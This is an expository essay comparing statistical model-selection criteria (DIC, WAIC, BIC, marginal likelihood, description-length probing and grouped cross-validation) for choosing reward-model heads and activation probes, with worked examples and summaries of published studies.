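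Efron's formula partly fills this gap. In a normal linear model with known noise variance and a normal prior, $D(\bar\theta)$ underestimates the deviance on fresh labels at the same inputs by exactly $2p_D$ on average, whatever the sample size. For example, with one unknown mean, a prior worth 10 observations, and 40 actual observations, $p_D$ is $40/50 = 0.8$. DIC therefore adds the correct 1.6, while AIC would add 2.

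### Which reward heads and probes meet the conditions

The theorem has ten formal assumptions, and a linear reward head or probe easily meets some of them. The log-likelihood must be differentiable eight times, and that of a logistic regression is infinitely differentiable. The prior must be equally smooth. A normal prior qualifies, but a Laplace prior, which some developers use to push weights to zero, does not because it has a sharp peak at zero.

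DIC also requires a single best parameter value. This condition fails if two features are identical, because the data then determine only the sum of their weights. The failure does little harm in a linear model with a proper prior, because the average weights still give the average score. It can be serious in models with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities inferred from the data. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, attribute meaningless and unstable plug-in estimates in such models to this lack of identifiability.

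Given the other assumptions, the posterior becomes normal as the data grow, but the theorem does not establish how much data is enough. Li and colleagues compared two models of the costs of 123 American electric utilities, each with seven parameters. The values of $p_D$ were only 5.6 and 6.1, even though the priors were vague. DIC favoured the second model by 0.9, and would have favoured it by 1.9 if the penalty had used the actual parameter count. In the limit this substitution makes no difference, so 123 observations were too few for the limit to be a close approximation.

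Observations may depend on one another, provided that the dependence fades with distance and the likelihood accounts for it. With preference data, the likelihood often doesn't. For example, a developer can turn an annotator's ranking of four responses into six pairs, but the six choices are not independent. In the extreme case where every pair appears twice, fitting noise reduces the deviance by twice as much, but $p_D$ stays at about $k$ because the posterior treats the copies as new evidence. The right penalty is then $4k$, but DIC adds only $2k$, so the chance that it admits a useless parameter rises from 16% to 32%.

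The candidate must also be close enough to the truth that $J$ and $I$ agree in the limit. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that omits a relevant feature whose coefficient shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The omission then raises the deviance by a roughly constant amount, however large the dataset. A candidate further from the truth than this scores worse than a good one by a margin that grows with $n$, so a modest error in its penalty hardly matters. The error can matter when every candidate is wrong to about the same degree. The right penalty is then $2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)$, which the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC) uses.

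For independent binary labels, the two penalties are often close. If a model gives a response a 73% chance of being preferred but only 65% of annotators prefer it, that pair contributes 19% more to $I$ than to $J$. If 81% prefer it, the pair contributes 19% less. Fitting balances overestimates against underestimates, so these discrepancies partly cancel. Annotator disagreement is therefore less of a problem for DIC's penalty than repeated or overlapping pairs.

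The most restrictive condition is that the number of parameters stays fixed while the dataset grows. Plummer's leverage calculation shows how quickly the error disappears. In a normal linear model with $k$ weights and equal leverages, DIC averages $n+k$ and the plug-in leave-one-out deviance averages $n^2/(n-k)$. The difference is

$$\frac{n^2}{n-k}-(n+k)=\frac{k^2}{n-k}.$$

| Weights | Observations | Average shortfall of DIC |
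|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.25 |

Keeping the shortfall below 1 takes slightly more than $k^2$ observations, or about 2,500 pairs for a head with 50 weights and about 250,000 for one with 500. A prior that constrains the weights lowers the requirement, because $p_D$ replaces $k$. A larger shortfall may be harmless if the candidates' scores are far apart or the candidates have similar numbers of weights. But if the number of weights grows in proportion to the data, the shortfall grows too. Li and colleagues therefore exclude models that treat latent variables as parameters when the number of latent variables grows with the sample. This rules out a reward model with separate weights for each annotator if more data means more annotators.

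### The argument from using the data twice

Using the data twice does not by itself show that DIC's penalty is too small to correct for the reuse. Gelman and colleagues note that AIC, which uses the data twice in the same way, becomes equal to leave-one-out cross-validation as the data grow, and that DIC is a variation of criteria with the same property for plug-in predictions. Leave-one-out cross-validation scores each observation with a model fitted without it, so the two approaches could not converge if double use favoured overfitted models regardless of the penalty.

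Suppose there are 1,000 observations and two linear models. One has ten useful weights, and the other adds ten useless ones. The training deviance averages 990 for the smaller model and 980 for the larger, so choosing by training deviance alone would favor the wrong model. DIC averages 1,010 for the smaller model and 1,020 for the larger, which are also the plug-in losses on fresh labels. DIC picks the larger model only if the useless weights reduce the training deviance by more than 20, which occurs 3% of the time. With 20 useless weights, DIC picks the larger model 0.5% of the time. When its conditions hold, DIC is good at rejecting badly overfitted candidates, and most of its mistakes involve one or two surplus parameters.

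### The loss that a deployed reward model incurs

The plug-in loss is the relevant one for a deployed reward model, and the posterior-averaged loss that concerns Ando and van der Linde rarely applies, because developers normally deploy one set of weights. Even if a team keeps 4,000 posterior draws of a reward head and averages their scores, the results equal the scores from the average weights, because the score is linear in the weights.

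Averaging the draws' probabilities instead of their scores gives a prediction closer to even odds. If the posterior is normal, both methods still rank the same response higher in every pair, but the difference in probability could matter for a probe that raises an alarm only above 95%.

If anything, DIC's penalty is too large for predictions that average probabilities over the posterior. In a 2017 working paper, Li, Yu and Zeng derived a version of DIC for these predictions, with a smaller penalty. Gelman and colleagues prefer WAIC partly because Bayesian users of DIC average over the posterior when they predict. That is a good reason for those users to choose another criterion, but not for a team that deploys a single set of weights.

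Plummer's objection about leverage remains, because the shortfall of $k^2/(n-k)$ is an error in estimating the plug-in loss itself when the inputs are new.

### Overfitting that survives an unbiased score

An unbiased score can still pick the wrong model, because it is right only on average. Gelman and colleagues make this point about all corrections of this kind and about cross-validation. DIC's 16% chance of admitting a useless feature is an example, and it is not limited to the normal linear model. In any regular model with a large sample, the reduction in training deviance from one useless parameter follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The reduction therefore exceeds DIC's threshold of 2 with probability 0.157, and the threshold of 3 in Ando's simple criterion with probability 0.083.

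If a team adds useless parameters in a fixed order and picks the size with the lowest DIC, the chance of picking the right size settles at about 71% as the sequence of candidate models gets long, even with unlimited data. DIC is therefore not selection-consistent, meaning that the probability of picking the smallest correct model does not tend to 1 as the amount of data grows.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is selection-consistent under standard conditions. It replaces AIC's penalty of $2k$ with $k\log n$, so the improvement in fit needed to include a parameter rises with the sample size. The chance of including a useless parameter is 3.2% with 100 observations, 0.9% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 10,000. BIC still includes real effects given enough data, because the improvement in fit from a real effect grows in proportion to $n$, much faster than $\log n$.

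BIC, however, serves a different purpose. Gelman and colleagues explain that it approximates the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives the data before fitting, and that a complicated model can predict well and still have a poor BIC. Plummer (2006), in *Comment on Article by Celeux et al*, says the aim of DIC is to find a parsimonious description of the data, not to identify the true model. Consistency also presupposes that one of the candidates is true, and few people would claim that a linear formula for human preferences is true.

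How much the mistakes cost in prediction is easy to calculate for a normal linear model. Leaving out a parameter whose true value is $\delta$ standard errors from zero adds $\delta^2$ to the plug-in loss at the same inputs. Including it adds the squared error of its estimate, which averages 1. The table gives the average addition to the loss under four policies, with 1,000 observations:

| True effect, in standard errors | Always leave out | Always include | Choose by DIC | Choose by BIC |
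|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.06 |

Choosing by BIC gives a prediction error half a unit lower than choosing by DIC when the parameter is useless, but 1.8 units higher when the parameter has a weak effect. BIC's worst case also gets worse as the dataset grows, because its threshold rises and it leaves out larger effects. DIC is the better choice for a team that cares only about prediction and expects most of its features to have some effect.

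A single useless parameter has a negligible effect. Spread over 1,000 pairs, 0.57 units of deviance adds 0.0003 to the average Bradley–Terry loss, which might be around 0.55. But the effect adds up if a team screens many features. With 100 useless features, unrelated to one another and considered one at a time, the expected increase in deviance is 57 units. With 1,000 pairs, that adds 0.03 to the average loss, which is enough to cancel a real improvement, but with 100,000 pairs it adds only 0.0003.

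Chance has a larger effect when neither candidate contains the other, as with two probes that read different layers. The difference in DIC is then roughly a sum of $n$ differences in fit, one for each observation, and its standard deviation grows with $\sqrt n$. If the difference between the candidates' log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs, the difference in DIC over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard deviation of about 6.3. A gap of 5 to 10, which is substantial under the WinBUGS guidance, could easily be due to chance. A team can calculate the standard deviation for its own two candidates from their per-pair losses.

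## The case for other criteria computed on the training data

DIC simplifies the calculation by evaluating fit at a single average parameter value and measuring complexity from the total deviance of the dataset. WAIC and the marginal likelihood are the two main alternatives that avoid these shortcuts and still need no held-out labels. WAIC also combines fit with a penalty, but computes both observation by observation. The marginal likelihood needs no penalty because it scores each observation using only the observations before it.

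### WAIC

Sumio Watanabe introduced WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, in 2010. Given $S$ posterior draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$, it is

$$\text{WAIC} = -2\sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p(y_i\mid\theta_s)\Big) + 2\sum_{i=1}^n V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of $\log p(y_i\mid\theta)$ across the draws. The first term averages the probabilities that the draws give to each observation. The second penalises disagreement between the draws. If they all give a pair nearly the same probability, that pair adds almost nothing to the penalty. If they disagree, the model still has freedom there, and some of that freedom will have gone into fitting the pair's own label. The variances add up to roughly the number of parameters that the prior leaves free.

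WAIC and DIC are close for the ten pairs used in the hand calculation of DIC. Annotators preferred the longer response seven times, and the five draws gave that outcome an average probability of 0.673. The first term of WAIC is therefore $-2(7\log 0.673 + 3\log 0.327) = 12.250$. If we treat the five draws as the whole posterior, $V_i$ is 0.050 for each of the seven pairs and 0.216 for each of the other three, for a total of 0.998. WAIC is then 14.246, compared with 14.166 for DIC. The coin-flip model scores 13.863, which is slightly better on both criteria.

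This agreement is typical of simple models. Millar notes that the usual form of WAIC approaches DIC when the dataset is large and the model is regular and correctly specified. (A regular model has identifiable parameters and a posterior that becomes normal as the data grow.) A team choosing between small linear reward heads with thousands of pairs therefore gains little by switching from DIC to WAIC, which would still admit a useless feature about 16% of the time. Watanabe also defined a second form, $\bar D + 2\sum_i V_i$, which estimates the posterior-averaged loss and has the heavier penalty that van der Linde and Ando wanted. Millar sees some reason to prefer it, although the first form is more popular.

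### Models whose average parameters mean nothing

WAIC's main advantage is with models that are not regular. For example, suppose a tiny reward model with one hidden unit scores a response with feature $x$ as $v\tanh(wx)$. Each response gets the same score under $v=1, w=2$ as under $v=-1, w=-2$. With a symmetric prior, the posterior has a peak at each setting, and the posterior mean is $v=0, w=0$, a model that gives the two responses in every pair even odds.

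DIC is then badly misleading. Suppose that, for 400 pairs, the deviance averages 440 over the posterior but is 555 at the posterior mean. The complexity penalty $p_D$ is then $440-555=-115$, which lowers DIC from 440 to 325. WAIC is unaffected because it never averages parameters. It uses only the probability that each draw gives to each observation, which is the same at both peaks. Watanabe proved that WAIC is unbiased in large samples for models like this, and also when no candidate is true.

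The second part of that result matters for regular models too. When a regular model is wrong, the sum of the $V_i$ approaches $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)$, the quantity in the Takeuchi criterion, whereas $p_D$ stays near $k$. WAIC can therefore correct for some of the misspecification that DIC ignores.

WAIC needs the data to be divided into independent pieces, which is awkward for time series and networks but can be useful for preference data. If every pair appears twice and we treat the copies as separate observations, WAIC's penalty is about $2k$, the same as DIC's and half of what it should be. If we treat each pair and its copy as one observation, there are half as many observations, but the variance of each one's log-likelihood is four times as large, so the penalty doubles to the correct $4k$. A team could likewise treat the six pairs from one annotator's ranking of four responses as one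 observation. DIC has no equivalent adjustment, because its penalty depends only on the total deviance.

### The link to leave-one-out cross-validation

WAIC's penalty can look arbitrary, but it comes from a short calculation. Write $\ell_i$ for $\log p(y_i\mid\theta)$, and let $m_i$ and $V_i$ be its posterior mean and variance. The model's log score for observation $i$, after training on all the data, is

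$$\log E\big[e^{\ell_i}\big] \approx m_i + \tfrac12 V_i .$$

To remove the observation from the posterior, we divide by its likelihood. The log score when the observation is left out is therefore

$$-\log E\big[e^{-\ell_i}\big] \approx m_i - \tfrac12 V_i .$$

The two scores differ by $V_i$, which is WAIC's penalty ($2V_i$ on the deviance scale). Millar sketches an equivalent argument, and Watanabe proved that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation agree as the data grow. For the five draws above, the exact leave-one-out formula gives 14.219 and WAIC gives 14.246.

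The approximation fails when $V_i$ is large, which happens when an observation largely determines its own prediction. WAIC therefore shares DIC's weakness with high-leverage observations, though to a lesser degree. Return to the two linear models fitted to 100 observations, where A has 5 weights and some misfit and B has 50 weights and none. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the expected values are:

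| Expected value | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 179 | 149 | B |
| Leave-one-out deviance, averaged probabilities | 179 | 169 | B |
| Leave-one-out deviance, plug-in | 183 | 200 | A |

WAIC picks the right model for predictions that average probabilities over the posterior, but it gives B a lead of 30 when the true lead is about 9. The last row applies to a team that deploys one set of weights, and there WAIC picks the wrong model, as DIC does. This happens because, as Gelman and colleagues point out, WAIC estimates how well the model predicts new labels at the training inputs, which can be much easier for a flexible model than predicting labels at new inputs.

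### Predicting each observation before using it

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the whole dataset before any fitting, averaged over the prior. By the chain rule of probability, we can write it as a product of forecasts:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)\,p(y_3\mid y_1,y_2)\cdots p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

The model predicts the first observation from the prior alone, updates on it, predicts the second, and so on. Each prediction is scored on an observation the model has not yet used, so there is no optimism to correct. This is the most direct answer to the complaint that DIC uses the data twice.

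In the example of the ten pairs, the probability that the longer response wins can be given a uniform prior. After $w$ wins in $m$ pairs, the forecast for another win is then $(w+1)/(m+2)$. If the seven wins come first, their forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 7/8, and their product is 1/8. The three losses then have forecasts of 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11, with a product of 1/165. The marginal likelihood is the product of all ten forecasts, 1/1,320, and is the same for any order of wins and losses. The coin-flip model gives the data a higher probability, 1/1,024, so it again scores better.

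Complexity worsens a model's score here because a flexible model forecasts poorly until it has seen enough data. After $i$ observations, a regular model with $k$ parameters has an expected deviance on the next observation that is about $k/i$ above the best possible. Summing this excess from the first observation to the last gives roughly $k\log n$, the penalty in BIC. AIC and DIC use a penalty of $2k$ because they estimate only the loss of the final, fully trained model.

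The marginal likelihood also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose we have enough data to determine all 50 weights of a reward head, and we widen the prior on each weight from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 1,000. The fitted head and its DIC hardly change, but the prior density near the fitted weights falls by a factor of 100 for each weight, which worsens the marginal likelihood by $2\times50\times\log 100 \approx 460$ on the deviance scale. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, note that the marginal likelihood can differ greatly between two models whose predictions are identical. They don't consider this a drawback, because they see the marginal likelihood as a test of the prior, not of the trained model.

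### Description length for probes

Researchers who study language models have used this kind of score to compare probes. A probe's accuracy often hardly differs between a trained network and a randomly initialised one, so Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations have a clear relationship to the labels, a probe learns it from few examples and the labels take few bits to transmit.

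Their online code is the chain rule applied in blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels at the full cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$\text{code length} = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m}\;\sum_{i\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid \hat w_{j-1})}.$$

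Here $B_1,\dots,B_m$ are the blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first, and $\hat w_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on every block before $B_j$. The method needs no prior and no posterior draws, so it works with any ordinary training script.

Suppose a reward head has 1,000 preference pairs, split into blocks that end at pairs 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. The first block takes 125 bits. If the average Bradley–Terry losses on the other three are 0.66, 0.60 and 0.57, those blocks take 747 bits, for a total of 872. Sending the labels without a model would take 1,000 bits. Multiplying the 872 bits by $2\log 2$ converts them to a deviance of 1,208. Computing the code length requires three fits, on 125, 250 and 500 pairs.

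Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which sends an approximate posterior for the probe's weights and then the labels. They tested both codes with ELMo, a language model from 2018, on seven tasks, including tagging parts of speech and linking pronouns to the people they refer to. For each task they compared the trained network with a copy whose weights above the word-embedding layer were random. For part-of-speech tagging from the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one. The online code lengths differed much more clearly, at 192 and 294 kilobits. Code length also separated real tags from random ones in cases where accuracy did not.

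Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. In a separate tagging experiment, the second layer of ELMo was more accurate than the first with one seed (97.48% to 97.38%) and less accurate with another (97.31% to 97.48%). The first layer had the shorter code with all five seeds.

Stability doesn't guarantee that the shorter code belongs to the better probe. In classifying relations between words, the second layer had higher accuracy than the first, 77.0% to 75.2%. The online code was slightly shorter for the second layer (8.6 kilobits to 8.8), but the variational code was shorter for the first (8.0 to 8.4). On the pronoun task, the variational code was even slightly shorter for the second layer of the random network than for that of the trained one. Voita and Titov describe the two codes as agreeing, which is true of the large differences but not of the small ones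 that matter when a team chooses between neighbouring layers. They also used a labelled development set to decide when to stop training their standard probes, so the online code as they ran it did not depend on the training data alone.

### Bayesian probing

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, used the marginal likelihood itself to choose probes. They treated each combination of a representation and a probe as one model, approximated its marginal likelihood, and chose the probe with the highest value for each representation. They chose among linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, and also chose the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and acts as a normal prior on them.

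The experiments covered 28 tasks, most of them grammatical tasks in six languages. Random representations never beat pretrained ones. The older fastText word vectors beat BERT, a pretrained language model, on tense and on all the word-level tasks in Turkish, while BERT was better at labelling grammatical dependencies. Linear probes were seldom the best on the word-level and dependency tasks, except with random representations, for which the best probe predicted the most common label.

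Immer and colleagues' result on weight decay is the most relevant to reward heads. With weak weight decay, a linear probe for German parts of speech overfitted. The gap between its training and test losses widened, and its marginal likelihood also fell. When they let each weight have its own decay strength, the method switched off a large group of weights in every representation. A team could set the regularisation of a reward head with thousands of features in the same way, without holding out any labels.

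But tuning the prior weakens the chain-rule argument. If a team picks the prior that gives its data the highest marginal likelihood, every observation has helped choose the prior that the forecasts start from. The effect is likely to be small when the team tunes a single decay strength, but tuning one for each weight makes overfitting possible again, because there are then as many tuned quantities as weights. Lotfi and colleagues found that tuning by marginal likelihood can lead to both underfitting and overfitting.

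*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a different objection, that a single number for the inductive bias of a representation cannot show what produces that bias. It instead proposes specific regularisers and estimates their strengths from a trained model. This is an objection to using the marginal likelihood as an explanation, so it matters less to a team that only needs to pick a probe.

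### When the marginal likelihood prefers the worse predictor

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, whereas a developer choosing a model wants to know how well the trained model will predict new data. By the chain rule, the marginal likelihood is a product of forecasts, each predicting one training point from the points before it. Early forecasts, based on little data, count as much as late ones, although a deployed model never has to make early forecasts again.

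Suppose a small reward head with a tight prior has an average loss of 0.59 per pair throughout. A larger head with a vague prior averages 0.95 over its first 100 pairs, while it is still learning, and 0.56 after that. Over 1,000 pairs their total losses are 590 and 599, so the marginal likelihood favours the small head by 18 on the deviance scale. That difference would be decisive by the thresholds in the WinBUGS guidance, but the larger head is the better one to deploy. The ranking reverses only after 1,300 pairs.

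Lotfi and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. Among trained neural networks with different architectures, the marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with performance on new data. They also concluded that the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around its peak, was a poor basis for choosing architectures. Immer and colleagues used the same kind of approximation for their probes. The approximation should work better for a linear probe with plenty of data, because the probe's posterior is then close to normal.

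The marginal likelihood is still useful for some questions. Lotfi and colleagues recommend it for testing fixed hypotheses and for finding constraints, such as the true number of dimensions in a dataset, where maximum likelihood always picks the largest number considered. It suits someone who wants to know whether annotators reward length at all.

For prediction, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early forecasts. Without the first 100 pairs, the totals in the example are 531 for the small head and 504 for the larger, so the criterion correctly picks the larger head. The result depends on which pairs come first, so a team would need to average over several orders.

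A reply, ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, accepts most of the criticism and calls the ordinary marginal likelihood "rarely the right choice for model selection". But it argues that the conditional version is so close to cross-validation that it is hardly a separate method, and shows with a small Bayesian regression that all of these scores can fail. It also finds that scoring each left-out observation separately often picks the best-predicting model more reliably than scoring them in sequence. This undermines the case for the marginal likelihood as a substitute for held-out data, since the conditional version improves on the ordinary one by being more like held-out evaluation. The remaining advantage is practical, since one can adjust thousands of settings at once by following the gradient of the conditional score.

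### A comparison on temperature extremes

If DIC were the weakest of these criteria, WAIC should beat it in a direct comparison. Leach, Ewans and Jonathan (2026) compared the two in *Model selection in extreme value regression*, using the hottest and coldest temperatures of each year in desert regions. Their 11 candidate models let the location, spread and tail shape of these extremes each stay constant or follow a trend over time, and have between 3 and 21 parameters.

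Leach and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from each of the 11 models, with 86 years of values under three climate scenarios, and fitted all 11 models to every dataset. They then used each criterion to pick a model and scored the pick by its error in estimating the change between 2025 and 2125 in the 100-year return value, the level that a year's extreme has a 1% chance of exceeding.

BIC did best, AIC came second, and DIC and WAIC were clearly worse. Leach and colleagues tested two versions of Ando's BPIC. The version that adds twice the actual number of parameters to $\bar D$ performed like AIC, and the version that adds $2p_D$ performed like DIC.

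Those two versions should agree in large samples from a regular model. Here the criteria that counted parameters did well and those that estimated the count from the posterior did badly, while the choice of deviance term made little difference. The problem therefore seems to lie in the estimated penalties, and Ando's heavier penalty did not fix it.

The design also favoured BIC. The true model was always among the candidates, and the score depended on extrapolating to 2125 from simulated records that end in 2100, which an unnecessary trend makes much less accurate. With 258 observations, BIC's penalty is 5.6 per parameter, so it seldom selects a model with an unnecessary trend. When nothing changed over time, it selected the correct model in every dataset. DIC and WAIC are designed to estimate how well a model predicts new data from the same source, which this study did not measure.

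Leach and colleagues tested the criteria on simulated data resembling their own instead of assuming that any one was best. This method is the more transferable part of their work. A team comparing reward heads could apply it by fitting its candidates, simulating preference labels from each one, and counting how often each criterion picks a head that predicts well.

### Choosing among models that fit their training data perfectly

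Scores based on training fit cannot distinguish between candidates that all fit their training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows how different such models can be. In one simulation with 4,096 noisy examples, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour rule both had a training error of 0.1%. On new data, the forest's error was 0.5 percentage points above the best possible, and the nearest-neighbour rule's was 12.5 points above it.

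Nikolaou's proposal is to look at how much a model's predictions depend on the sample it happened to see. Imagine retraining a model on many fresh samples and recording its prediction for one new input. If the prediction keeps changing, the noise in each sample is reaching it. Nikolaou calls the entropy of these predictions the expressed information. For two classes, if $\pi$ is the chance that a retrained model departs from its usual prediction and $\eta$ is the probability of the first class, the excess error at that input is exactly

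$$|2\eta-1|\,\pi \ \text{ if the usual prediction is right,}\qquad |2\eta-1|\,(1-\pi)\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

Among models whose usual predictions are right, the best is the one whose predictions change least when the training data changes. To estimate this from one dataset, a team splits it in half, trains a copy of each candidate on each half, and counts how often the two copies disagree on new inputs. This needs no labels beyond those in the training set, but it needs unlabelled inputs, which teams that work with language models usually have plenty of.

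A rigid model can be consistently wrong, so Nikolaou adds a second measure for pools that include such models. It treats the majority vote of all the candidates as the correct answer. If a candidate's usual prediction differs from the vote on a share $D$ of inputs, and its predictions depart from the usual one at rate $\pi$, its score for two classes is $D+\pi(1-2D)$. This would be its error rate if the vote were always right and departures were equally common on all inputs.

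The first test of this consensus score used five datasets and 19 candidates, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Nikolaou trained each candidate 12 times on random halves of the training data, generating new label errors each time. Nikolaou then measured regret, the chosen candidate's error on clean test labels minus the best candidate's. Mean regret was 0.0085 for the consensus score and 0.0219 for a holdout set with noisy labels. But few teams could reproduce these conditions, because they would need several independent sets of labels.

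The second test was more realistic, with one noisy set of labels for each of 15 datasets. Nikolaou used three kinds of label noise and five random seeds, making 225 cases. The table gives mean regret for six candidates designed to fit their training data perfectly, and for the full pool of 19.

| Method | Six perfect fitters | All 19 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 0.0136 | 0.0326 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.0098 | 0.0213 |
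| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.0056 | 0.0196 |
| Five-fold, corrected for label noise | 0.0057 | 0.0149 |
| Least expressed information, two halves | 0.0055 | 0.0748 |
| Consensus score, two halves | 0.0033 | 0.0220 |
| Consensus score, five overlapping folds | 0.0034 | 0.0287 |

Among the models that fit the training data perfectly, expressed information matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the compute, and the consensus score did better than both. In the full pool, expressed information alone was the worst method by far because it favoured rigid models. The consensus score still beat holdout there, but not five-fold cross-validation.

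In the full pool, the consensus score did worse with five overlapping folds than with two halves, even though five folds gave more models to compare. Any two of the five training sets share most of their examples. A wrong label appears in four of the five, so four models learn the same mistake and agree about nearby inputs, which makes the candidate look more stable than it is.

For a mixed pool and a single dataset, Nikolaou recommends cross-validation corrected for label noise, with expressed information as an extra check that takes little compute. The correction estimates how often each class is mislabelled as the other and adjusts the error rates accordingly. It can change the ranking only if mistakes are more common in one direction. In preference data with the two responses in random order, mistakes should be about equally common in both directions unless annotators favour a position,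 so ordinary cross-validation would give the same ranking. A probe for harmful requests is more likely to need the correction, since annotators may miss harmful requests more often than they label harmless ones as harmful. Nikolaou used small networks and datasets of at most about 2,000 examples, so these scores are still untested for choosing among large reward models.

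## The case for judging models only on held-out data

Most machine-learning teams judge models on held-out data by default. Cross-validation, which Nikolaou recommends for a mixed pool of candidates, is one version of this approach. In the basic form, a team divides its labelled data into three parts. It fits every candidate on a training set, chooses the one with the best score on a validation set, and reports the winner's score on a test set that was not used for fitting or choosing. DIC estimates how much a model's score on the training data overstates its performance on new data, and corrects for it. Held-out scores don't need this correction because each model is scored on labels that did not influence it.

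### Why held-out scores need so few assumptions

Suppose a team has finished training a reward model and scores it on $m$ held-out pairs. Let $\ell_j$ be the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $j$, and let $L$ be the average loss the model would have over an endless supply of new pairs. If the held-out pairs are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, then

$$E\Big[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \ell_j\Big] = L, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

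where $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss across pairs. The calculation treats the trained model as fixed, so it doesn't matter how the model got its weights. The team needs no posterior and no parameter count, and the model need not be regular.

The tiny reward model with two posterior peaks, whose DIC was misleadingly low, is therefore no harder to score on held-out data than a logistic regression. A team can also score models by whatever measure of error it cares about. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Very few real requests are attacks, so they most wanted to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic. They gave that error rate a weight of 50, against 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They then chose probes and alarm thresholds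 by the weighted error on validation data. DIC estimates only deviance, and the probe with the lowest deviance need not have the lowest weighted error.

The one demanding condition is that the held-out data come from the same source as the data the model will meet in use.

### K-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation

A single validation set wastes labels because each label is used only for fitting or only for scoring. Cross-validation uses every label for both. In K-fold cross-validation, a team randomly divides the data into $K$ parts of about equal size, called folds. It trains a candidate on all but one fold, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The candidate's score is the average over the folds. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single observation.

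The cross-validation average is slightly pessimistic because each model trains on less data than the final one will, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) point out in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. For a regular model with 50 weights trained on 1,000 pairs, the expected deviance on a new pair is about 0.05 above the best possible. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 800 pairs at a time, which raises this excess to 0.0625. The excess grows with the number of weights, so the distortion slightly favours simpler candidates. Gelman and colleagues give a correction but note that people rarely use it because it is usually small.

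Leave-one-out cross-validation needs $n$ fits, one for each data point, unless there is a shortcut, such as the leverage formula for linear regression. Cawley and Talbot use an equivalent formula for kernel ridge regression, a flexible classifier that is linear in a transformed set of features. When there is no shortcut, Gelman and colleagues suggest a moderate number of folds, such as ten.

### Keeping all pairs from one prompt together

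Cross-validation needs independent folds, and folds are not independent when preference pairs that share a prompt are split between them. If a developer turns each ranking of four responses into six pairs and assigns the pairs to five folds at random, each held-out pair has a $1-0.2^5$ chance, or more than 99.9%, of having at least one of the other five pairs from the same ranking in the training data. If the training data show that response A beat B and that B beat C, the held-out comparison of A with C is hardly a test. A model that memorises individual responses will score well on it but may do badly on new prompts.

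The remedy is to assign whole prompts, rather than individual pairs, to folds, so that all six pairs from a prompt are either in the training data or in the held-out fold. A single split should also be made by prompt. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets. They built their jailbreak tests (attacks disguised to get past safeguards) by rewriting attack prompts from the evaluation set, so the originals were not in the training data either.

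Grouping also affects the standard error. A thousand pairs from 167 prompts contain less information than a thousand pairs from a thousand prompts. If the model always judged the six pairs from a prompt either all correctly or all incorrectly, the test would have only 167 independent results. A team should therefore compute one average per prompt and base the standard error on the variation between those averages.

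The right grouping for cross-validation depends on what will be new when the model is in use. Gelman and colleagues compare models of a coaching programme's effect in eight schools. The model that estimates each school's effect separately has a DIC of 70.6, but it cannot be cross-validated by leaving out schools because it cannot make predictions for a school without data. A reward model with separate weights for each annotator raises the same issue. Leaving out prompts tests how well it predicts familiar annotators' choices on new prompts, while leaving out annotators tests whether it can predict the choices of new annotators.

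### How three research groups chose their models

Kramár and colleagues followed the three-part method closely when choosing between random seeds. They trained each type of probe from 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on the test set. Choosing this seed instead of the one with median validation loss lowered test loss by 0.008 on average across probe types, although the median reduction was only 0.003. The type of probe mattered more, since test loss with median seeds ranged from 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over the prompt to 0.025 for the best type.

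They chose the final probe type less strictly, because they had already seen the test results. The probe they selected had a test error of 2.64%, and two others had 2.50% and 2.53%. They passed over the probe at 2.50% because its result was much less certain. Since they did not pick the lowest test error, 2.64% is probably close to the selected probe's true error. The linear probe's error was 6.18%, too far above 2.64% for the way they chose to explain the difference.

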